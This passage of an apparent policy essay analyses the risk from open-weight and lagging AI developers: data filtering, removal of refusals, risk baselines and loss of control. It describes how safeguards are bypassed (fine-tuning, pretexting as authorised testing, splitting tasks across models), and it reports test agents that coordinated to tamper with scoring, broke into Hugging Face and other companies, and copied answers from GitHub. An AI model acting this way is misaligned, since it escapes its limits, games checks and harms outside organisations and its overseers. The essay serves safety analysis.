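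If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, an attacker can't give it that ability just by removing its refusals. The attacker has to train the model to do it, which takes more data, computing power and expertise.

The simplest way to produce such a model is to remove dangerous text before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then fine-tuned the models on this kind of material, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as models that relied on safety training added after pretraining. Filtering did not reduce the models' unrelated abilities, and it used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that went into training.

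Filtering has limits. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents. More importantly, a filtered model could still use dangerous information it is given, such as from a textbook or a scientific paper, and an attacker could connect it to a search engine to find more. This might help him less than a model that already knows the subject, just as a novice is worse than an expert at finding and judging papers, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

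The effect of filtering also depends on how much data is removed and what the filtering targets. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some hazardous text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut, and found no clear difference in biology, so the remaining data was evidently enough to learn from. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work best when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but works poorly on narrow topics and on general tendencies such as willingness to comply.

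This is a problem for cybersecurity, where a model that can find a flaw to fix it can usually also find one to exploit. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between useful and dangerous skills as an open problem, along with whether a model can work out dangerous skills from harmless data. Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking while keeping programming is therefore harder than removing virology from a general assistant, and its effect is harder to predict.

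Outsiders rarely know how much a company filters its training data. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that large AI companies could afford this kind of work but were "incredibly secretive" about their data. When an open-weight developer is this secretive, outsiders can't tell whether it has taken one of the few precautions that still work after release.

A second approach is to make a finished model resist tampering. Some developers train it against simulated attacks, and others try to erase knowledge it already has (unlearning). The results so far are disappointing. Inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same models, the best defences last only several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues tried seven defences on three models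 and found none that withstood strong attacks without damaging the model's abilities. One defence lowered the worst harmfulness score of a Llama model by 0.12, but the defended model's score on a knowledge test had fallen from about 45 to 18 per cent before any attack.

The newest idea is to have a model learn dangerous subjects in a part that the developer can later delete. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that the technology company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Before training, the developer adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. Training on virology then mainly updates the virology module, and updates the part shared by all subjects less often or not at all. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

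They tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on its data, and the deletion held up well when they fine-tuned the model on the missing subject. In the same test, a model that had undergone unlearning instead recovered nearly all its knowledge, which suggests that unlearning had only suppressed it.

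Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a company that wants a version for virologists and another for the public has to train twice. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 possible versions. The modular method also did better than filtering when half of the training data had no topic labels, which is closer to real conditions.

A company that publishes weights could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers and publish a version without the dangerous modules. Being careful would then cost it less revenue, because it could still sell the abilities it left out of the public version.

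The method is far from ready. The largest model Roland and colleagues trained had 5 billion parameters, about a six-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and they have not yet worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions. Encouragingly, the gap between models' knowledge of retained and deleted subjects widened as the models grew, but larger models still knew more about the deleted subject than smaller ones did. Anthropic has not used the method in its products.

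### Why missing refusals matter less than missing tests

If anyone can cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusals, a determined attacker gains little when the developer never adds them. Suppose that refusals on an open-weight model stop only two of the 100 would-be attackers in the earlier example. Leaving the refusals out then adds 0.0018 expected catastrophes, while publishing the model with them adds as much as 0.0837.

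GLM-5.2 attracted attention because it refused none of the dangerous tasks SaferAI gave it. But even if it had refused them all, people would soon have made copies with the refusals removed. Critics of careless open-weight developers may therefore be focusing on the wrong lapse. It matters more whether Z.ai knew what the model could do without refusals, and whether those capabilities were a reason to keep the weights private.

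Refusals on open-weight models stop people who act on impulse or don't know where to find an altered copy, and they still work on services that host the original version. They also give a short period of protection before someone publishes a version without them. This could matter a good deal for everyday harms, where many offenders make little effort. Refusals probably do less to prevent a catastrophe, which is more likely to come from someone willing to spend a few hours looking for an altered copy.

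Three other lapses make a bigger difference. The most serious is publishing a model that is dangerous without its refusals, because the developer can't undo it later. Another is skipping testing, or testing only the version with refusals, because the developer then makes an irreversible decision without knowing how dangerous the model is without them. The third is leaving dangerous knowledge in the model when filtering could have removed it with modest drawbacks. Some legitimate biologists would lose a useful tool, but the loss is small if they can get the same help from a closed model whose developer vets users.

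Safeguards still matter when a lagging developer sells a closed model. Customers can't alter the weights, so refusals, filters and bans are the main barriers to misuse, and leaving them out can add nearly as much risk as publishing the weights. xAI's weak safeguards on a closed model may therefore be a worse lapse than equally weak refusals on an open one.

### The open letter of July 2026

Anyone arguing against publishing dangerous weights has to account for what people would lose. The dispute over open weights became urgent in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies it suspected of stealing American research through distillation.

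The industry replied with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. Microsoft organised it and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon, and OpenAI joined later (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The letter argued that closed models are not safe merely because they are closed, since they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure" and weakens competition. It also argued that open weights let a large community examine a model, find its weaknesses and improve its safeguards.

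Open weights benefit both the organisations that use them and researchers. AISI notes that an organisation can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and pay only for the computing. Nobody can raise the price or withdraw the model later. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models for resistance to tampering only because they could download them.

Defenders also use open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, which critics had singled out for its missing safeguards. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help investigate and contain the breach, according to ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026).

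Amodei answered for Anthropic three days after the letter's date. He said he had never wanted a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepted that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because those he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

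He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted mandatory testing before release to settle the question for each model. He added that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Anthropic sells closed models, but most of the signatories also have a commercial interest, since they sell chips, cloud computing or products that cheap open models make more valuable.

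The evidence on safeguards favours Amodei. In three years of open research, people have learned a great deal about how safeguards fail but have not developed refusal training that survives fine-tuning. The most promising methods are applied before or during pretraining, so access to someone else's finished weights is less useful for developing them. How much open models help defenders probably depends on the field. They help most when defenders can find and fix flaws quickly, as the Hugging Face case suggests, and least against a virus that takes years to counter.

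A more optimistic view is that open-weight models will not matter much because stronger closed models will neutralise them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, expects governments to have far more capable systems by the time someone releases a very dangerous open-weight model, so any terrorist group using the weaker model would probably be discovered and fail. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, replies that this depends on governments watching people who run open models almost everywhere, which no government is close to doing and many people would find intolerable. The reply is persuasive for lags of a few months, because Kokotajlo's view requires frontier models to be so much more capable that they can counter whatever the weaker models make possible.

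### Documented misuse in 2026

Attackers used open-weight models in serious crimes in 2026, but most documented cases still involved closed models. The best comparison comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which studied four hacking groups active between May and August. Their targets included health care organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), summarising a WIRED report, says the groups mainly used versions of Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models. All four got past the safeguards, often by presenting their attacks as authorised security testing.

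Other evidence also suggests that malicious users often choose closed models. Anthropic disrupted a Russian-speaking espionage group that had used Claude against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and criminals who had used it to steal over a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Transmit Security, which sells fraud protection, reports that CrowdStrike found far more mentions of ChatGPT than of any other model in posts on criminal forums. These posts suggest which models criminals find convenient, though they aren't evidence of actual attacks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram uses mostly closed AI to plan attacks.

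Open-weight models play a smaller but growing part in AI misuse. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began handing routine work to AI and using it to write advanced malware. Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (July 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. But Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

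Criminals also sell altered open-weight models to one another, for between $6 and $990 a month. The Russian security company BI.ZONE tested the most popular ones for *Dark AI* and found that none could produce a working attack tool. The models saved experienced attackers time but did little for novices. That finding will quickly become outdated if sellers switch to stronger models. Flashpoint, another security company, saw more attackers running open AI tools on their own machines in the first half of 2026.

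These sources probably undercount open-weight models. Anthropic can report what its customers do because it can see their activity, but nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's own computer. CrowdStrike could study its four groups only because they had left their servers open to the internet. Closed models' lead over open-weight ones is therefore probably smaller in reality than in the known cases, though the undercount probably doesn't explain all of it.

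For ordinary hacking, attackers' success with closed models supports the argument that a lagging developer adds little risk. Lawfare describes an unskilled attacker who got what he wanted from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with very little resistance, and who could now do the same on his own machine with an open-weight Qwen model. Since the closed models already helped him, he hardly needs the open one.

In biology, by contrast, a company's ability to monitor its users may matter more than its models' refusals. In 2026, Anthropic stopped several scientists whose research with its models could have helped develop biological weapons, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The company could not tell whether they meant harm, but stopped them as a precaution. If they had used an open-weight model on their own hardware, no one would have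 been able to notice them.

The strongest closed models are an exception to the pattern in hacking too. All the malicious cyber activity that Anthropic found on its services up to August involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Mythos or Fable, which have stronger safeguards against such use. Attackers may have broken through those safeguards without Anthropic noticing. But if the safeguards are holding, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model close to Mythos Preview, gives attackers capabilities they have not been able to get from Anthropic.

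## How small lags and small increases in risk add up

Few releases by lagging developers make as much difference as GLM-5.3 did. Most new models are only slightly more useful to an attacker than those already available, and most arrive only a little sooner than a comparable model from a careful developer would have. So a developer can often say truthfully that its own lapse made little difference, but the small differences from many successive lapses can add up to a large one.

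### Comparing each model with the last one

Suppose a developer may release a model if it raises the risk of a catastrophe by no more than 5 per cent, compared with a world that has only the models already available. The first release takes the risk from 1 to 1.05. The next developer starts from 1.05 and may go up to 1.1025. In general,

risk after n releases = starting risk × 1.05^n

Ten releases therefore raise the risk by about 63 per cent, and 15 double it, although every developer stayed within the limit.

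Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect and consider it plausible, especially if no regulator or other body monitors the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls it "risk creep" in its 2025 report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make risk grow exponentially. In particular, it criticizes developers that judge each open-weight release against their own previous one, calling this "bad risk management policy".

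Real models tend to improve in small steps. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 set a record for open-weight models with 139.7 points on Epoch AI's general capability index. Ten later models broke the record in turn, ending with Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 in July 2026. Nine of the ten beat the previous record by less than three points, and several of those gains were smaller than the margin of error. The ten gains totaled nearly 18 points, more than the frontier gains in a year. The index measures general ability, so it can't show how much the danger rose. But a developer that compared its model only with the previous record holder would nearly always have found little difference.

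### What a fixed baseline prevents and what it costs

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it changes whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

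A fixed baseline stops the drift because small increases accumulate when measured against it. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent above the 2023 level. Three releases that each add 5 per cent stay within the limit, since together they add just under 16 per cent. A fourth would bring the total to almost 22 per cent, so its developer has to strengthen the safeguards or keep the weights private, even if the model hardly differs from the third.

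That seems unfair to the fourth developer, and it may not achieve much. If the other three models stay on the market, one company's restraint barely lowers the total. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed standard could hold back developers that keep to it while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that it ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI. A 2023 baseline also gets harder to measure every year, because researchers need a comparison group of people who work without AI, and there are fewer of them.

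In 2025 the leading companies used different baselines. According to the Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. Meta asked whether a model enabled anything "net new", and counted other companies' frontier models among the tools people already had. Google's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats a release as less likely to increase risk materially if a rival's model has the same dangerous capability and less effective safeguards.

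A baseline can even rise before anyone releases a new model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a company might include in its baseline the models it expects its competitors to release. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so.

A moving baseline doesn't have to allow more risk over time, though. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Under that rule the baseline can move only towards safety. The AI versions let risk rise because they compare a new model with the riskiest one available and then allow a little extra risk. The transport rule would be hard for AI developers to meet, since a more capable model is usually more dangerous unless its safeguards improve as well. A company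 with a closed model could try, but a developer that publishes weights would find it much harder because few of its safeguards keep working after release.

A developer could also report both the increase in risk over existing models and the total increase since a fixed date. This would take little extra work once it had done the tests, and it would reveal the gradual rise in risk without holding the latest developer responsible for all of it. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues, who favour lighter treatment for models well behind the frontier, also adopt "red lines", which are outcomes unacceptable in any case, and "yellow lines", which give early warning of them. Because a red line is a fixed limit, it could correct for a baseline that moves as new models are released. But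 Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, where the limit would matter most.

### Chains of lags

A dangerous capability usually reaches the public in steps. A leading developer builds it, a rival offers it as a closed service, somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, and eventually people can run an altered copy on cheap hardware. Each step takes some months, and the total of these delays is the time defenders have before the last step is complete.

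Epoch AI's scores let us trace one level of general ability through these steps. OpenAI's o1 passed 142 points in December 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed at the end of March 2025, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B-Thinking in July. By April 2026, about fifteen and a half months after o1, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 had passed it too. That model has 31 billion parameters, small enough to run on a powerful desktop computer. The dates in the middle are less certain than they look, because a version of DeepSeek's R1 fell just 0.03 points short of this level two months before Alibaba's model reached it.

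Removing the refusals adds almost no time to the last step. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done it to thousands of open-weight text models.

Suppose each of the three steps had taken a month less. In the table, we use the half-life of seven and a half months estimated earlier for flaws in open-source software, and assume that defenders begin when the leader's model appears.

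| Who has the capability | Months after the leader | With each step a month shorter | Weaknesses still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed rival | 3.5 | 2.5 | 72%, rising to 79% |
| Anyone who can run a large open-weight model | 7.5 | 5.5 | 50%, rising to 60% |
| Anyone with a good desktop computer | 15.5 | 12.5 | 24%, rising to 31% |

The last group would get the capability three months sooner and find about a third more weaknesses still open, even though no developer had shortened the wait by more than a month. If defenders worked faster, fewer weaknesses would remain, but losing three months would increase that number by a larger proportion. If they fixed half of the remaining weaknesses every three months, for example, the share still open would double, from about 3 to 6 per cent.

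Some lapses do save a developer this kind of time. A developer that skips a month of testing can release a month earlier, and one that sells a closed model without watching for bulk copying lets followers start distilling it sooner.

The time savings add up only where each step depends on the one before. An open-weight developer that relies on its own research won't finish earlier because a closed rival did. In the example, Google trained Gemma 4 itself, so it probably didn't need to wait for Alibaba. Distillation does depend on an earlier model, and so does altering a published model, which requires its weights. Since some steps may not depend on earlier ones, the table is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

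A developer can also remove a whole step. If the closed rival in the example had published its weights, anyone with enough hardware could have had the capability four months earlier. Defenders would have lost more time than if every step had been a month shorter. So a careless release does the most damage when it comes early in the chain, from a developer only slightly behind the leader.

### The same lag when progress is faster

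A lag in months says little about the difference in ability unless one also knows how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI found that it had advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had improved by about six points a year. The conversion is

gap in points = lag in months × points per year ÷ 12

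| Lag | At 6 points a year | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 6 months | 3 | 7 | 14 |

These figures fit Epoch AI's direct measurements. By its stricter rule, the best open-weight models were six months behind in early 2026. That lag converts to seven points, and Epoch AI measured an average gap of eight. If the pace of progress doubled again, a six-month lag would equal 14 points, which is about the gap between o1 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two models OpenAI released almost 14 months apart.

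A wider gap helps defenders who can use the best models. An attacker with a laggard's model would face software that a much stronger model had already searched for flaws. Of all the consequences of fast progress, this one best supports the argument that laggards matter little.

But the harm an attacker can do with a model depends on what the model can do, regardless of how far ahead the leaders are. Suppose a dangerous ability lies 14 points above today's frontier and the laggard stays six months behind. At the present rate of progress, the frontier reaches it in 12 months and the laggard in 18. At twice that rate, they take six and 12 months. The lag is the same, but a country that starts building vaccine capacity today has a year before the laggard reaches that ability, instead of a year and a half.

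Defenders would also have to deal with more at once. If a new dangerous ability appeared every seven points, a six-month lag would include one at the present rate of progress and two at double that rate. The same officials and software maintainers would have to prepare for both.

Faster AI progress could make careless laggards more or less dangerous, depending on whether defences speed up too. A software company that has AI write and check its patches gets faster as the models improve. Clinical trials, factories and legislatures mostly don't get faster, so in biology, where defence relies on them, faster progress probably makes a laggard's lapse worse. In cybersecurity, it could make a lapse more or less harmful, depending largely on how many organisations can use the best models.

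The evidence so far suggests that laggards roughly keep up when progress speeds up, rather than falling further behind. Epoch AI's estimates of the average lag have stayed at three to four months despite the acceleration of late 2024.

### Combining a guarded model with an unguarded one

So far, each model has added to the danger separately, but attackers can also combine them.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) ran the first large test of this. They paired strong models that refused harmful requests with weaker models that complied but lacked the skill. They gave the strong model only harmless parts of a task, then used the weak model to turn the results to the harmful purpose. For the largest experiment, they had Claude 3 Opus generate 100 programming problems with three possible security flaws each, and counted a success when the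 code worked and contained the chosen flaw. GPT-4 judged the code, and the researchers judged the images produced in another experiment.

| Task | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate flaw (Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B) | 0% | 3% | 43% |
| Explicit images of unusual scenes (DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Hacking scripts (Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral 8x7B) | Under 2% | 11% | 22% |

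Splitting a task might have helped by itself, so they also gave all the parts to the same model. This mostly did no better than a single request, which means the gain came from combining different models. Success tended to rise when either model improved.

The gain wasn't always large. Mixtral produced flawed code in 25 per cent of cases on its own, and adding Claude 3 Opus raised this only to 31 per cent. If an unguarded model can already do most of what an attacker wants, a stronger model adds less. The tasks were also artificial, and the models are now more than two years old.

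Later tests suggest that the problem persists in newer models. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that guarded models as recent as GPT-5 still gave indirect help with questions too hard for a weak model, although many older misuse tests were so easy that an attacker didn't need a frontier model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a guarded model's harmless answers closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the two models on dangerous tasks. Training on harmful answers closed more of the gap, so the safeguards reduced the help but didn't eliminate it.

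These results make a single risk assessment at release less reliable. An open-weight model might add little danger when it is released, but more a year later, when a leader releases a stronger guarded model that someone could pair with it. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep reassessing a model for as long as it is in use, though a developer that has published the weights can do little about any new risks it finds.

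Leaders can defend themselves to some extent. Brown and colleagues found it promising to monitor all of a customer's requests together, since a series of harmless questions may look suspicious as a whole. This is harder when a laggard doesn't monitor its model, because the customer sends the openly harmful requests there. Those are the easiest to recognise, and without them the leader sees only the innocent part of the project.

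An attacker who combines models mostly needs the most capable guarded model and the most capable unguarded one, so the number of possible pairs (45 for ten models) is less alarming than it sounds. Another unguarded model changes little unless it is more capable than every existing unguarded model, in which case it improves the best pair available.

### When small increases don't add up

The 63 per cent in the first example holds only if every release adds to the risk. Once attackers have full access to a capability, as they do after the first unguarded release in the example of 100 would-be attackers, risk stops growing until somebody releases a better model.

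This is a good reason not to count all releases as equally dangerous. But the "in full" condition is hard to meet, because a model that does nothing new may still be cheaper or run on hardware that more people own, and so reach attackers the earlier model didn't.

Defences can also improve faster than the danger grows. If each release raises the risk by a share r, and defenders then cut it by a share d before the next one,

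risk after n releases = starting risk × [(1 + r)(1 − d)]^n

If each increase is 5 per cent and each cut is 10 per cent, the risk is about 43 per cent lower after ten releases. If each cut is only 2 per cent, the risk is about 33 per cent higher.

The ten open-weight records between January 2025 and July 2026 came 54 days apart on average. If defenders remove risk at a steady rate, the largest increase per record they could cancel out is the amount of risk they remove in 54 days.

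| Time defenders need to halve the risk | Largest increase per record they could cancel |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 51% |
| 7.5 months | 18% |
| 24 months | 5% |

This is more encouraging than the first example. Even defenders who need two years to halve the risk could just about keep up with increases of 5 per cent. Defenders work faster in software, so releases there would have to increase the risk by much more than 5 per cent before the total rose.

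The calculation depends, however, on old defences working against new abilities. A patch protects against the flaw it fixes, and a vaccine against one virus or its close relatives. When a model enables a kind of attack that nobody has prepared for, defenders have to start nearly from scratch. The objection is therefore strongest when successive models make familiar attacks slightly easier, and weakest when several small improvements together make a new attack possible.

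A developer can estimate how much risk its own model adds by testing it, but it can't tell from those tests whether the total risk is rising or falling. To find that out, someone would also have to track other releases and the progress of defences, and compare the total risk with its level on a fixed date.

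## Loss of control when more developers are careless

Every badly trained or badly contained AI system adds a separate chance of losing control, whatever other models are on the market. Misuse is different because an attacker needs only one source of help.

### How the chances combine

Suppose each of n systems has the same chance p of seriously escaping its developer's control, and the failures are independent. Then

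chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each system independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 per cent with two systems and 4.9 per cent with five. Williams and colleagues use the case of two models to explain why a company has even less excuse for copying a rival's weak precautions against loss of control than for copying its weak precautions against misuse.

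The same arithmetic gives the effect of a single lapse:

added risk = chance that no other system fails × (chance if careless − chance if careful)

If four other systems carry a 1 per cent risk each, and following the norm would cut a lagging developer's own risk from 1 to 0.1 per cent, breaking it adds 0.86 of a percentage point to the total risk, compared with 0.9 if there were no other systems. Other developers' carelessness therefore makes almost no difference here to the risk that one more careless developer adds. In the example of 100 would-be attackers, by contrast, an existing unguarded model could reduce the added risk to nothing.

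The failures won't be fully independent, because developers use similar training methods and often the same software and suppliers. Suppose half of each system's 1 per cent risk comes from a shared cause that makes all of them fail together. The chance that at least one of five systems fails is then about 3 per cent, instead of the 4.9 per cent it would be if failures were independent. If the whole risk is shared, the chance is 1 per cent, the same as for one system. But the average number of failures stays at 0.05, because several systems are more likely to fail together. If five systems out of control are five times as dangerous as one, the shared cause doesn't lower the overall danger.

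Williams and colleagues warned in October 2025 that escaped AI systems might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. Nine months later, more than a thousand AI agents exchanged code and strategies inside a single company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

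Some of the tasks had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a message where others could find it, in a service that agents used to install software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

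Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag, so they organised large projects to fool or tamper with the program. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

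The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion three days before the alarm.

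OpenAI could have caught this sooner. It already used automated monitors to read many models' reasoning and flag misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In late May, one of its teams had also seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in July did not grasp what that meant. In a later experiment, the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

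Precautions may therefore matter a great deal. If they cut each developer's risk of causing a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, five careful developers would together pose a risk of about 0.05 per cent. If one of the five skipped them, the total would be about 1.04 per cent, nearly all of it from that developer. A single experiment can't establish that precautions generally work this well, but even if they reduced risk only tenfold, the careless developer would still account for most of the total.

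The outside investigation was narrow. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They focused on activity from 7 to 13 July and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. They did not examine the safeguards, so the claims about what monitors would have caught are OpenAI's own. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use.

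### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the worst of the four cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most people use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it identified them as real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

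Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation, but it later withdrew much of that explanation. When its researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5's targets were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blames reckless pursuit of the task and a bias towards interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what they had done, which makes these cases less alarming than the one at OpenAI.

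Google's incident happened in May 2026. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that a Gemini model guessed its way into three websites that it treated as part of the test. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes that case to a configuration error.

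The same testing firm, Irregular, links these cases. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all got into outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. (OpenAI's cases there were separate from the Hugging Face attack.) Irregular was also running Google's test. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, the firm acknowledged that it had unintentionally made internet access available. One supplier's mistake was therefore a shared cause of failure that exposed four developers at about the same time, and better checks at that supplier could have protected all four.

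### Why laggards may add little for now

These cases support the view that the danger comes mainly from leading developers. The most serious incident happened at OpenAI, with a model more capable than most developers can build, and the agents had to exploit previously unknown software flaws to get out. A weaker model might have stayed stuck on its impossible task. If a lagging developer's system can't cause a catastrophe even when nobody controls it, its p is close to zero, and adding more such systems barely changes the total risk.

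Kimi K3 had its own incident, which fits this view. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model reached the open internet during a test by the security firm Frontier Security and copied the test's answers from the code-sharing site GitHub. The model did not hack anyone, and British and American testers had found it far weaker than the best closed models at building exploits.

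A model six months behind the frontier should also be easier to contain, because it is less likely to be much smarter than the people containing it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. If the weaker model does get out, the leading developers' stronger systems might find it and shut it down.

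This argument is weaker when containment is poor, though. Kimi K3 did not have to break anything to reach GitHub, and the models in Irregular's tests did not have to break out either. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether to blame the model or the testers' setup of its environment. A careless developer can lose the safety benefit of having a weaker model by containing it poorly.

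The record of incidents also depends on who looked for them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, missed one of the four cases. It then searched 481 million. A developer that keeps poor records or never reads them will have little to disclose, so a lack of disclosures from developers behind the frontier is weak evidence that they have had no incidents. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Meta, too, is slightly behind the frontier.

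None of these incidents required a public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warned in January 2025 that a model could pursue unintended goals while its developer was still training it or using it internally, so tests just before release would come too late. After the Hugging Face attack, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Delaying a model's release therefore does not protect people if the developer runs it carelessly in the meantime.

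On present evidence, most of the risk of losing control comes from frontier developers, because only their systems both behave this way and can do serious damage. How long this remains true depends on how far other developers lag behind the frontier.

### When a laggard's model becomes dangerous

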